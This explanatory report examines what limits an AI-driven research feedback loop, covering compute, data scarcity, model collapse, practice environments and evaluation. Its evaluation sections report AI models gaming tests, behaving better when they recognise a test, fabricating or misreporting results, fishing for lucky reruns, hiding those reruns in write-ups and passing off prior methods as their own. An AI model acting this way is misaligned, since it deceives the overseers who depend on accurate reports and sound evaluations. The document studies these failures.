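The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is its inference compute for research divided by the compute each one uses. More efficient software lowers the compute per researcher. More capable models may raise it, because they are larger or think for longer. If efficiency doubles but the new model does three times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only two thirds as many researchers as before. The laboratory still gains if each one does more than 1.5 times as much research as before.

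OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, this share must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, or from 0.01 to 1 percent.

AI use per person has grown quickly. In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In a November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI's own cost is probably below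 these list prices, but chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time.

If AI does all the research and σ is 1, a laboratory's best choice is to give experiments the fraction a of its chips, which is two thirds on Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and AI researchers the rest. If the inputs are complements, the share for AI researchers should shrink as they become cheaper to run, because the laboratory is short of experiments. If they are substitutes, that share should grow. The recent rise at OpenAI doesn't distinguish these cases, since agents were also becoming able to do more of the work. Once automation is nearly complete, whether the share rises or falls would be useful evidence about σ.

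Research can also make AI researchers cheaper, which creates a second feedback loop. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more of them, and they find improvements to both inference and training. Take the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.6, in which hardening is 0.5 and one percent more training efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent. Suppose that the same figures hold for discoveries about inference, and that one percent more AI researchers speeds up both kinds of discovery by 0.2 percent. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the inference loop adds

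(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2)) = 0.4

and the total reaches the threshold of 1. The limit on AI researchers is thus one that the loop can partly loosen for itself.

At present, though, returns on extra spending on agents seem to diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test from July 2026 in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each one percent of speed-up, kept finding improvements for longer. The agent's results come from a single run on a heavily optimised program, so they are better evidence about that kind of task than about AI research in general. If the 0.2 in the example fell to zero, there would be no inference loop.

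OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase doesn't show how much more research AI labour can get from a fixed supply of chips.

### When hardware caps deployment

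A laboratory may discover how to build a better model before it has the hardware to do so. Data centres need power, cooling and network equipment as well as chips, and construction can't speed up just because software research has. Burtsev models this by comparing the compute that available infrastructure can supply with the compute a given capability requires.

*Hardware headroom* is the ratio of the two on the date software alone would have reached the AGI mark. Burtsev uses the earlier scenario with a gain of 3. ASI requires 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the compute supply grows by about 28 percent a year. If deployed capability follows software or hardware, whichever is behind, these assumptions give the following delays.

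| Hardware headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

With a headroom of 2, the laboratory reaches AGI with twice the compute it needs. It runs short later, because its compute requirement then grows faster than its supply.

Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and the supply has recently grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a headroom of 0.75 would delay AGI by only three months and would not delay ASI. The cap matters mainly if growth in chips slows sharply, whether from power shortages, lack of money or deliberate limits.

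In Burtsev's model, the cap doesn't change the loop gain at a given level of capability. A laboratory short of hardware can keep making discoveries and use them when the chips arrive, so capability may jump when a new data centre opens. But the AI researchers are themselves deployed models, so while the cap holds, a discovery that requires a larger model can't improve them and adds nothing to the recursive gain. A discovery that reduces the compute a model needs can still improve them, which gives a laboratory at the cap a strong reason to work on efficiency.

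## Data as a brake

Even when chips are plentiful, data can slow the research loop in two ways. First, useful human data can run short, so that better algorithms add less to capability than before. Second, models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse from one generation to the next, which is itself a feedback loop.

### When human data runs short

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses an enormous amount of text. Post-training then uses smaller and more specialised data, such as expert answers and practice tasks. Models have already been trained on nearly all the good human text on the public internet, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the training-data industry on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

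An invented example shows how a fixed stock of data limits the loop. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of error and its capability is 100 divided by its error, so capability starts at 1. Half the initial error comes from limited compute and is inversely proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A. The other half comes from limited data and stays at 50. Doubling A cuts total error to 75 and raises capability to 1.33. A tenfold gain in A raises capability to 1.82, and no algorithm can take it past 2 without more data.

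Suppose that each one percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2 percent, and that research hardening is 0.5. At first, a one percent gain in A adds half a percent to capability, so the recursive gain is 0.6 and the loop gain R is 1.2. Once A has risen by 40 percent, R falls to 1 and acceleration ends, with capability only 17 percent above its starting level. After a tenfold rise in A, R is about 0.2. A fixed stock of data therefore lowers the gain before capability reaches the ceiling that the data also imposes.

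The example assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, the data half of the error would shrink too. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, describes it as weak evidence because small changes to the fitting method can reverse the result.

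### Data progress and algorithmic progress

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for a large share of what is usually measured as gains in algorithmic efficiency. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

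Millidge argues from experience, without detailed measurements, but proposes a test: training old and new model designs on both old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, did roughly this. It tested every combination of seven model recipes and seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest training budget, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the newest model recipe by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, so together they come to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

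These models were very small and could learn only a limited amount from their training text. A large model has more capacity to spare for mediocre text, so filtering may help it less. Many model improvements also made larger training runs possible, a benefit that small tests can't measure. The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a newer data set, did worse than the 2019 one, probably because the tests didn't cover the patents, legal opinions and scientific papers it had added.

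The main rival explanation, discussed in the previous section, is that a few algorithms produce larger gains as training budgets grow. Ho thinks both explanations matter. Ho's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, which implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Capabilities also rose in the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that rise more easily than scale does.

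Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Fogelson, who coauthored the study that traced most gains to scale, points out that the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they do useful tasks. A data set full of maths problems could raise maths scores a lot without improving predictions of ordinary web pages. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach holds both data and model size fixed and finds that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year.

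The answer affects estimates of loop gain, because these usually compare growth in A with growth in research effort. Suppose A has doubled 1.2 times for each doubling of a company's research staff, which suggests that R would be 1.2 under full automation. If two thirds of that progress came from data written by a growing number of outside experts, the staff's research produced only 0.4 doublings. R would then be 0.4 if AI replaced the staff but not the experts, once the supply of expert data stopped growing. It would be 1.2 if AI could replace the experts as well.

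The kind of data work that produced the gains also matters. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering of pretraining text as a one-time boost, whereas post-training data may be easier to expand and automate. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the write-up of the crossed experiment, notes that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements by training on different versions of the data and comparing the results. If data explains most past progress, a shortage of training compute hinders the loop less than the scale explanation implies, but only if AI can keep finding or making better data.

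### Models that learn from models

The obvious way to make more data is to have models write it. But when each model learns only from the previous model's output, quality declines until the output is useless. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made this danger, called model collapse, widely known.

The simplest case involves no language at all. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and draw 100 numbers from it. Fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. A sample's numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average only 99 percent of the previous one. With n numbers per round, the expected variance after T rounds is

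(1 − 1/n)^T

With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 rounds and to less than 1 percent after 500. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the true mean and the next round samples from a curve centred on that average. Eventually the curve becomes a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

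Rare cases disappear first. In the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three units from the centre. By the time the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, fewer than one in a million do, even if the centre hasn't moved. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls this loss of unusual cases early collapse, and the later narrowing of everything else late collapse.

In control terms, the loop has a gain of exactly 1 for errors in the mean. Each round carries the old error forward in full and adds a new one. Real data lowers that gain. If ten of every 100 numbers come fresh from the original curve, only 90 percent of an error survives each round, and the expected variance settles at about 95 percent of its true value. With one real number in every 100, it settles at about 66 percent, which is poor but well above zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise concludes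 that even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

Keeping all the old data also works, even with no new real data. In round T, the new numbers make up only 1/T of the total, so their error moves the average by only 1/T as much as it otherwise would. The variances of these errors add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

times the error variance of a single fit to real data. Dey and Donoho showed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) that this limit holds for a wide class of statistical models. Replacing the data, by contrast, doubles the error variance after a single synthetic round.

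Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, showed that under standard smoothness conditions, which they think neural networks mostly satisfy, a model can stay close to the truth even as the real share of its data shrinks towards zero. The number of samples per round has to grow with the number of rounds, but only very slowly. They also constructed unusual distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second can fail badly even though the original data is still there, so accumulating data is not guaranteed to work for every kind of model.

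*Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. This seems to contradict the more optimistic results, but a model can stop improving without getting worse each round. When flawed data stays a fixed share of the total, it causes an error that more of the same data can't remove, which limits capability. Replacing all the data, by contrast, makes the loop unstable. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that some proofs show that a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse, and that readers have wrongly taken this to mean it is necessary.

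Companies also rarely train on model output without filtering it first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but with one that had more information about digits than the generator, they became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

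In one theoretical analysis, repeatedly filtering synthetic data with a checker pulls the model towards the checker's estimate, so the checker's error limits the improvement. If the model starts ten units from the truth and the checker is three units off, the model improves until it is about three units off. If the model starts only two units off, the same checker eventually makes it worse. A stricter filter changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. Synthetic data can therefore teach a model something new only if the checker adds information the model lacks. Such a checker might be a person, a stronger model or a program that runs the code.

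### Practice environments

Reinforcement learning depends on such checkers. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. A reinforcement learning environment is the setting for those attempts, such as a code repository with tests or a working copy of a shopping website. It supplies tasks and scores, so the model can generate its own training data instead of learning from text people wrote.

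Good environments built by people are expensive. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for *State of RL envs*, who mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Recordings of real work are also expensive. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete work process.

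Training on a task often costs more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text) and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Reusing the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories to pay for good ones, but the arithmetic shows why training on a bad task wastes money even if the task was free.

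Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including at least one success, but at a success rate of 0.1 percent the chance is only 6 percent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Faster progress therefore uses up tasks faster, and a laboratory that wants to keep accelerating needs a supply that grows as its models improve.

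AI can now do much of the work of building environments, at least for software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one system in which separate agents set up the code, write the tests and describe the problem. In another, agents break a working system so that a model can practise repairing it. Generating environments costs very little. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of producing command-line environments, and each made 100 verified environments with fewer than three million tokens. At Mechanize's token price, that is about 40 cents per environment. These environments are probably simpler than the tasks people sell for $2,000, so the actual saving is smaller than the prices suggest.

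Data quality is harder to automate. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), an AI system built practice websites, but only 48.6 percent of the tasks on them could be completed. A model that trains on such websites is penalized for failures it didn't cause. Training improved after the researchers verified the sites. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a model writes in one pass are easier than their complicated wording suggests, so models of similar ability can often solve them.

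Other work tries to match the difficulty of training data to the model's ability. *SPADE* (2026) trains an environment designer together with the model that uses the environments, so the tasks get harder as the model improves. *AutoSFT* (2026) uses an agent that reads a model's test results, finds skills with too few training examples, and writes more. Both are small versions of a loop in which better models produce better training data.

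### What this does to loop gain

The earlier example had a fixed stock of data. The table shows what happens if data instead grows with capability and everything else stays the same.

| Extra data from a 1% gain in capability | R at the start | Rise in A before R falls to 1 | Ceiling on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.4-fold | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 4-fold | 4 |
| 0.9% | 2.2 | Almost 4,000-fold | 1,024 |
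| 1% | 2.4 | Never | None |

If the data supply responds only weakly to capability, the acceleration ends only slightly later, but if the supply almost keeps pace, data does not slow progress for a very long time. The figures depend on the invented error formula, but the steep rise between 0.5 and 0.9 percent means that a modest improvement in AI-built data could prolong the acceleration considerably.

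Which row applies depends mostly on whether a program can check the answers. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* observes that reinforcement learning has worked best in areas where programs can do this, such as maths and code. AI-made data concentrates on the same areas. For example, the agents in *Autodata* (2026) are allowed to write only questions with one-sentence answers that a checker can reliably compare with a reference. If the checkers are reliable, which is a separate problem, data probably doesn't lower the gain much or impose a nearby ceiling for tasks like these. Compute becomes the brake instead, because training on each new task takes chips.

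For tasks without a reliable check, such as judging which research direction will pay off in two years, models still depend on people for most of the training signal. The top rows of the table are more realistic for these tasks, and a shortage of data lowers the gain well before it imposes a ceiling. Such shortages are one possible cause of the gap between narrow and broad capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The research loop needs both checkable and uncheckable work. Code and small experiments are easy to check, so AI can generate its own practice for much of the daily work, but it may get better at choosing what to work on only as fast as people can teach it.

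Millidge expects slower progress because current models depend on so much human effort. If a laboratory needs experts to cover every skill by hand, the models still lack a general ability to learn, and adding one environment after another seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Having AI build the environments reduces the human effort needed, but the models may still lack that general ability, because a model could practise on a million AI-built coding tasks without getting better at anything else.

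Companies still buy a great deal of human expertise. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to those professionals, so a large share of the data supply still grows with the number of people paid to produce it.

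## Evaluation and human judgment as a brake

People supply much of the training data, and they also decide which research results to use. An improvement made by AI adds nothing to the loop until someone tests it, accepts it and builds it into the successor model. Burtsev expresses this as a product:

recursive gain = pass-through × potential gain

The potential gain is what better AI would add to research productivity if every useful result reached the successor. In the earlier example, with a potential gain of 1.2 and a hardening of 0.5, the loop stayed above the threshold even with half the gain wasted. It would fall to the threshold if pass-through dropped to about 42 percent.

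Pass-through in this formula applies only to the extra work that a better model produces. If reviewers can approve 40 changes a week and AI raises the number of proposals from 40 to 50, four fifths of all proposals get through, but the increase adds nothing unless the reviewers can pick out the best 40 without taking longer. Burtsev therefore lets pass-through depend on the volume of work as well as on capability, since human review, experiments and secure systems for running code all have limited capacity.

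### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the rest comes to dominate the running time. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Coding and experiments take 90, and AI can speed those up, but people need the other 10 to choose the question and judge the results.

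| Speed of AI's part | Length of project | Overall speed-up | Share of time that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | None | 10% |
| 2 times faster | 55 days | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 92% |
| Instant | 10 days | 10 | 100% |

If a project takes 100 days and ten of those are human work, AI can make it at most ten times faster as long as the human work still takes ten days. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI automates least to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

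The loop gain falls as each further speed-up brings less benefit. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of two training processes, with days in place of compute.

The limit still applies when many projects run at once. If a project used to take a hundred days of a researcher's work and now takes ten days of their judgment, the same staff can handle at most ten times as many projects.

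AI can also lengthen the human part by producing unfamiliar code and results that take longer to check. If the extra checking doubles the human part from ten days to twenty, a tenfold speed-up of AI's part makes the project only 3.4 times faster, and the ceiling on the project's overall speed-up drops from tenfold to fivefold.

Judgment also affects how useful the other 90 days are, an effect that Amdahl's law leaves out. If agents run ten times as many experiments but are half as likely to choose a useful one, the laboratory gets only five times as many useful results.

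### Evaluation as a sensor

In AI research, benchmarks, code tests and expert reviews determine which changes go into the next model. This evaluation serves the same function as the thermometer in a thermostat. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator and reads three degrees too high, the heating works as designed, but the room stays three degrees too cold.

Slow evaluation lengthens the feedback delay because every improvement has to wait for the result. If proposals also arrive faster than the laboratory can evaluate them, a queue forms and pass-through falls.

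A fast but inaccurate evaluation causes different problems. Suppose a test accepts 90 percent of useful changes and 10 percent of useless ones. If people propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are useful, the test accepts 90 useful changes and 90 useless ones. If AI then raises the number of proposals to 10,000, of which 200 are useful, the test accepts 180 useful changes and 980 useless ones. The laboratory has twice as many real improvements as before, but it has to find them among 1,160 accepted changes, about 85 percent of which are useless.

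Chance alone can make a useless method look good if someone tries it often enough. If the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points above. Repeating the best run removes this bias but takes more compute.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a model's score rises by ten points, but four of them come from exploiting flaws in the test. Only the other six reflect progress that helps research. If the model then writes or grades the tests for its successor, it may reward the same tricks, and the loop amplifies them. Benchmark scores can then keep rising faster than real capability. The same can happen with safety, because a developer that selects models that pass a safety test favours both models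 that behave well and models that recognise that they are being tested.

Evaluators have already run into this problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested before. OpenAI also acknowledged cases of "fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

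Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. But cheating rates are measured in tests, and a model may cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested. In a tentative experiment by peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

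Some of the improvement between the two versions is probably real, since the rate also fell without the extra line, but a test that a model recognises could greatly overstate the improvement. Some of the cheating was also hard to spot. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders were wrongly accusing Fable 5.2, until a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

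It is less clear whether training on test scores makes models care about the scores themselves. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by training models on synthetic documents about what the grader wanted and what someone else, such as the user, wanted, then checking which of the two the models tried to please after different amounts of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

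### When a model checks its own work

Errors have many chances to enter a long research project. If a project has 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, and any failure ruins the result, the project succeeds 37 percent of the time. A checker that catches and fixes nine out of ten errors raises this to 90 percent. An accurate checker that is easy to run would therefore greatly increase pass-through, and the easiest candidate to run is the model that did the work.

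Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, analyse what happens when a model repeatedly revises its own answers. Each answer is either correct or incorrect. In every round, the model fixes some share of the incorrect answers, the error correction rate (ECR), and spoils some share of the correct ones, the error introduction rate (EIR). If a share p of the answers is correct now, the share after another round is

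p × (1 − EIR) + (1 − p) × ECR

This is an improvement only if

ECR/EIR > p/(1 − p)

At 80 percent accuracy, a model must fix errors at more than four times the rate at which it introduces them, because there are four times as many correct answers to spoil. Out of 100 answers, a model that spoils 5 percent of the 80 correct ones loses four. To raise its accuracy, it must fix more than four of the 20 incorrect ones, or more than 20 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, the ratio of the two rates must exceed 19.

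If the two rates stay constant, accuracy settles at ECR/(ECR + EIR). A model that fixes 30 percent of errors and spoils 5 percent of correct answers in each round goes from 80 percent accuracy to 82, then 83.3, and levels off at about 86. Answers that start at 95 percent accuracy decline to the same level. In control terms, the loop is stable, because each round reduces the gap between accuracy and that level to 65 percent of its previous size. But accuracy can settle below where it started, much as repeated filtering of synthetic data pulls a model towards the filter's own errors.

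*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect and notes its especial relevance to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) independently arrives at the same two rates and tests them on other models and tasks.

Self-correction often helps. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), it improved the pooled results of all the models on every benchmark. Gemini Pro, a strong model, gained only modestly on two hard benchmarks, as expected from the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, even when the clue was good.

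A model can fail to correct its own error because it does not notice the error or does not know how to fix it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separated the two causes by telling models whether their answers were right, without revealing the correct answer. This raised the accuracy of five models by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over unaided self-reflection, but the models varied widely in how many of the flagged errors they fixed. Revisions after the first, up to five in total, added almost nothing. If each revision fixed the same share of the remaining errors, the gains would shrink but continue, so the errors that survive one revision are probably harder for the same model to fix.

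These results concern models correcting answers to fixed questions, so they are only an analogy for research. A research result can be partly right, and a new experiment provides evidence that rereading an answer doesn't. A laboratory can also have a different model or a person check the result. The base-rate effect probably does carry over to research. The better a training recipe is, the more ways there are to damage it, so evaluation has to become more accurate as research advances.

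### Two tests on whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test Epoch AI built to see whether models can make a discovery from start to finish. The agents had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

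On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of its improvement came from repeating runs. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the figure at 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their methods in detail as if they were new and effective, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Epoch AI's researchers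 had to check every result themselves, which is work that automation was supposed to save.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

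The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a human project that worked. Most human attempts to beat a strong method presumably fail too, and a fairer comparison would include them. The comparison also rests on a single discovery. These limits don't excuse the misleading write-ups, which matter more to a laboratory that wants to rely on AI reports without checking them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents by human judgment rather than a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000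 of model use and additional GPU time.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and presented the failures as substantial negative findings. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

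The main problem here was how the agents responded to evaluation (the controller, in control terms), rather than the evaluation itself (the sensor). The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, and these reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The separate agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

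Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ from Epoch AI's because the goals differed, since an agent chasing a score has more to gain from lucky reruns than one writing a paper for expert reviewers. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

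### The cost of checking delegated tasks

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

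How much time such an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Take a task that would occupy a researcher for three hours, and suppose that the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. With a 46 percent success rate and half an hour of checking, the task costs the researcher an average of

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

which saves almost a third of the time. If checking takes two hours, the average is 3.6 hours and delegating is slower than doing the work. Under these assumptions, delegation saves time only if checking takes a smaller fraction of the original working time than the agent's success rate. The limit is 79 percent of the working time for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code. Real failures often leave something useful behind, so these limits are somewhat too strict.

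An agent may do well at speeding up one small program with a clear target and still fail at changing a large system that has to keep working. This could explain why the figure for serving code is low even though Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help a good deal with making finished models faster.

People also choose which tasks to delegate, so the 46 percent overstates what agents could do across all research if people avoid tasks that agents would fail. If people delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rise since March understates the progress. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so a "success" on longer tasks often includes some human judgment. An AI classifier decided which tasks succeeded, and it can make mistakes.

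The September report also sorted agents' work by type, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks. These range from deciding what to work on, through design, coding, running experiments and analysis, to communicating the results. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That small share is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision that redirects a month of work may take only one sentence to write. However, OpenAI also stated that people still make these decisions.

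### Evidence that AI judgment is improving

Human judgment is a lasting brake only if AI doesn't learn to replace it. Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of research "taste", the sense of which problems and results are worth pursuing, as one reason human labour might become a bottleneck.

AI has already taken over some of the checking. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that developers increasingly use AI to write code, write tests for it and check it. It also reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 50 percent reliability, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, roughly 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by early 2026. Longer tasks require an agent to notice mistakes and change course more often, so some ability to judge its own work must have improved.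 But the tasks are mostly software with a clear definition of success, and at 50 percent reliability a person still has to find out which attempts failed.

Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes practical judgment, but deciding whether an experiment is worth running is harder to learn because it may take months to find out whether the decision was right.

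The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are the most direct evidence about research judgment. A reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would provide a training signal for better researchers, and progress could then be quick. But both reviewed papers deserved rejection, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers were accurate or would reject any paper. Testing them on a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out.

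AI systems would not have to judge research perfectly to compete with people. The NeurIPS conference has twice sent a set of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Researchers at an AI company know their own projects much better than conference reviewers know the papers they review, so their decisions are probably more consistent, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

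The best models still fall short of the standard for employees on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65 percent. In an earlier trial by an Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November on six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee.

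This gap between benchmark scores and real work could close quickly, and it may become harder to tell when it has. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming both stronger and harder to measure.

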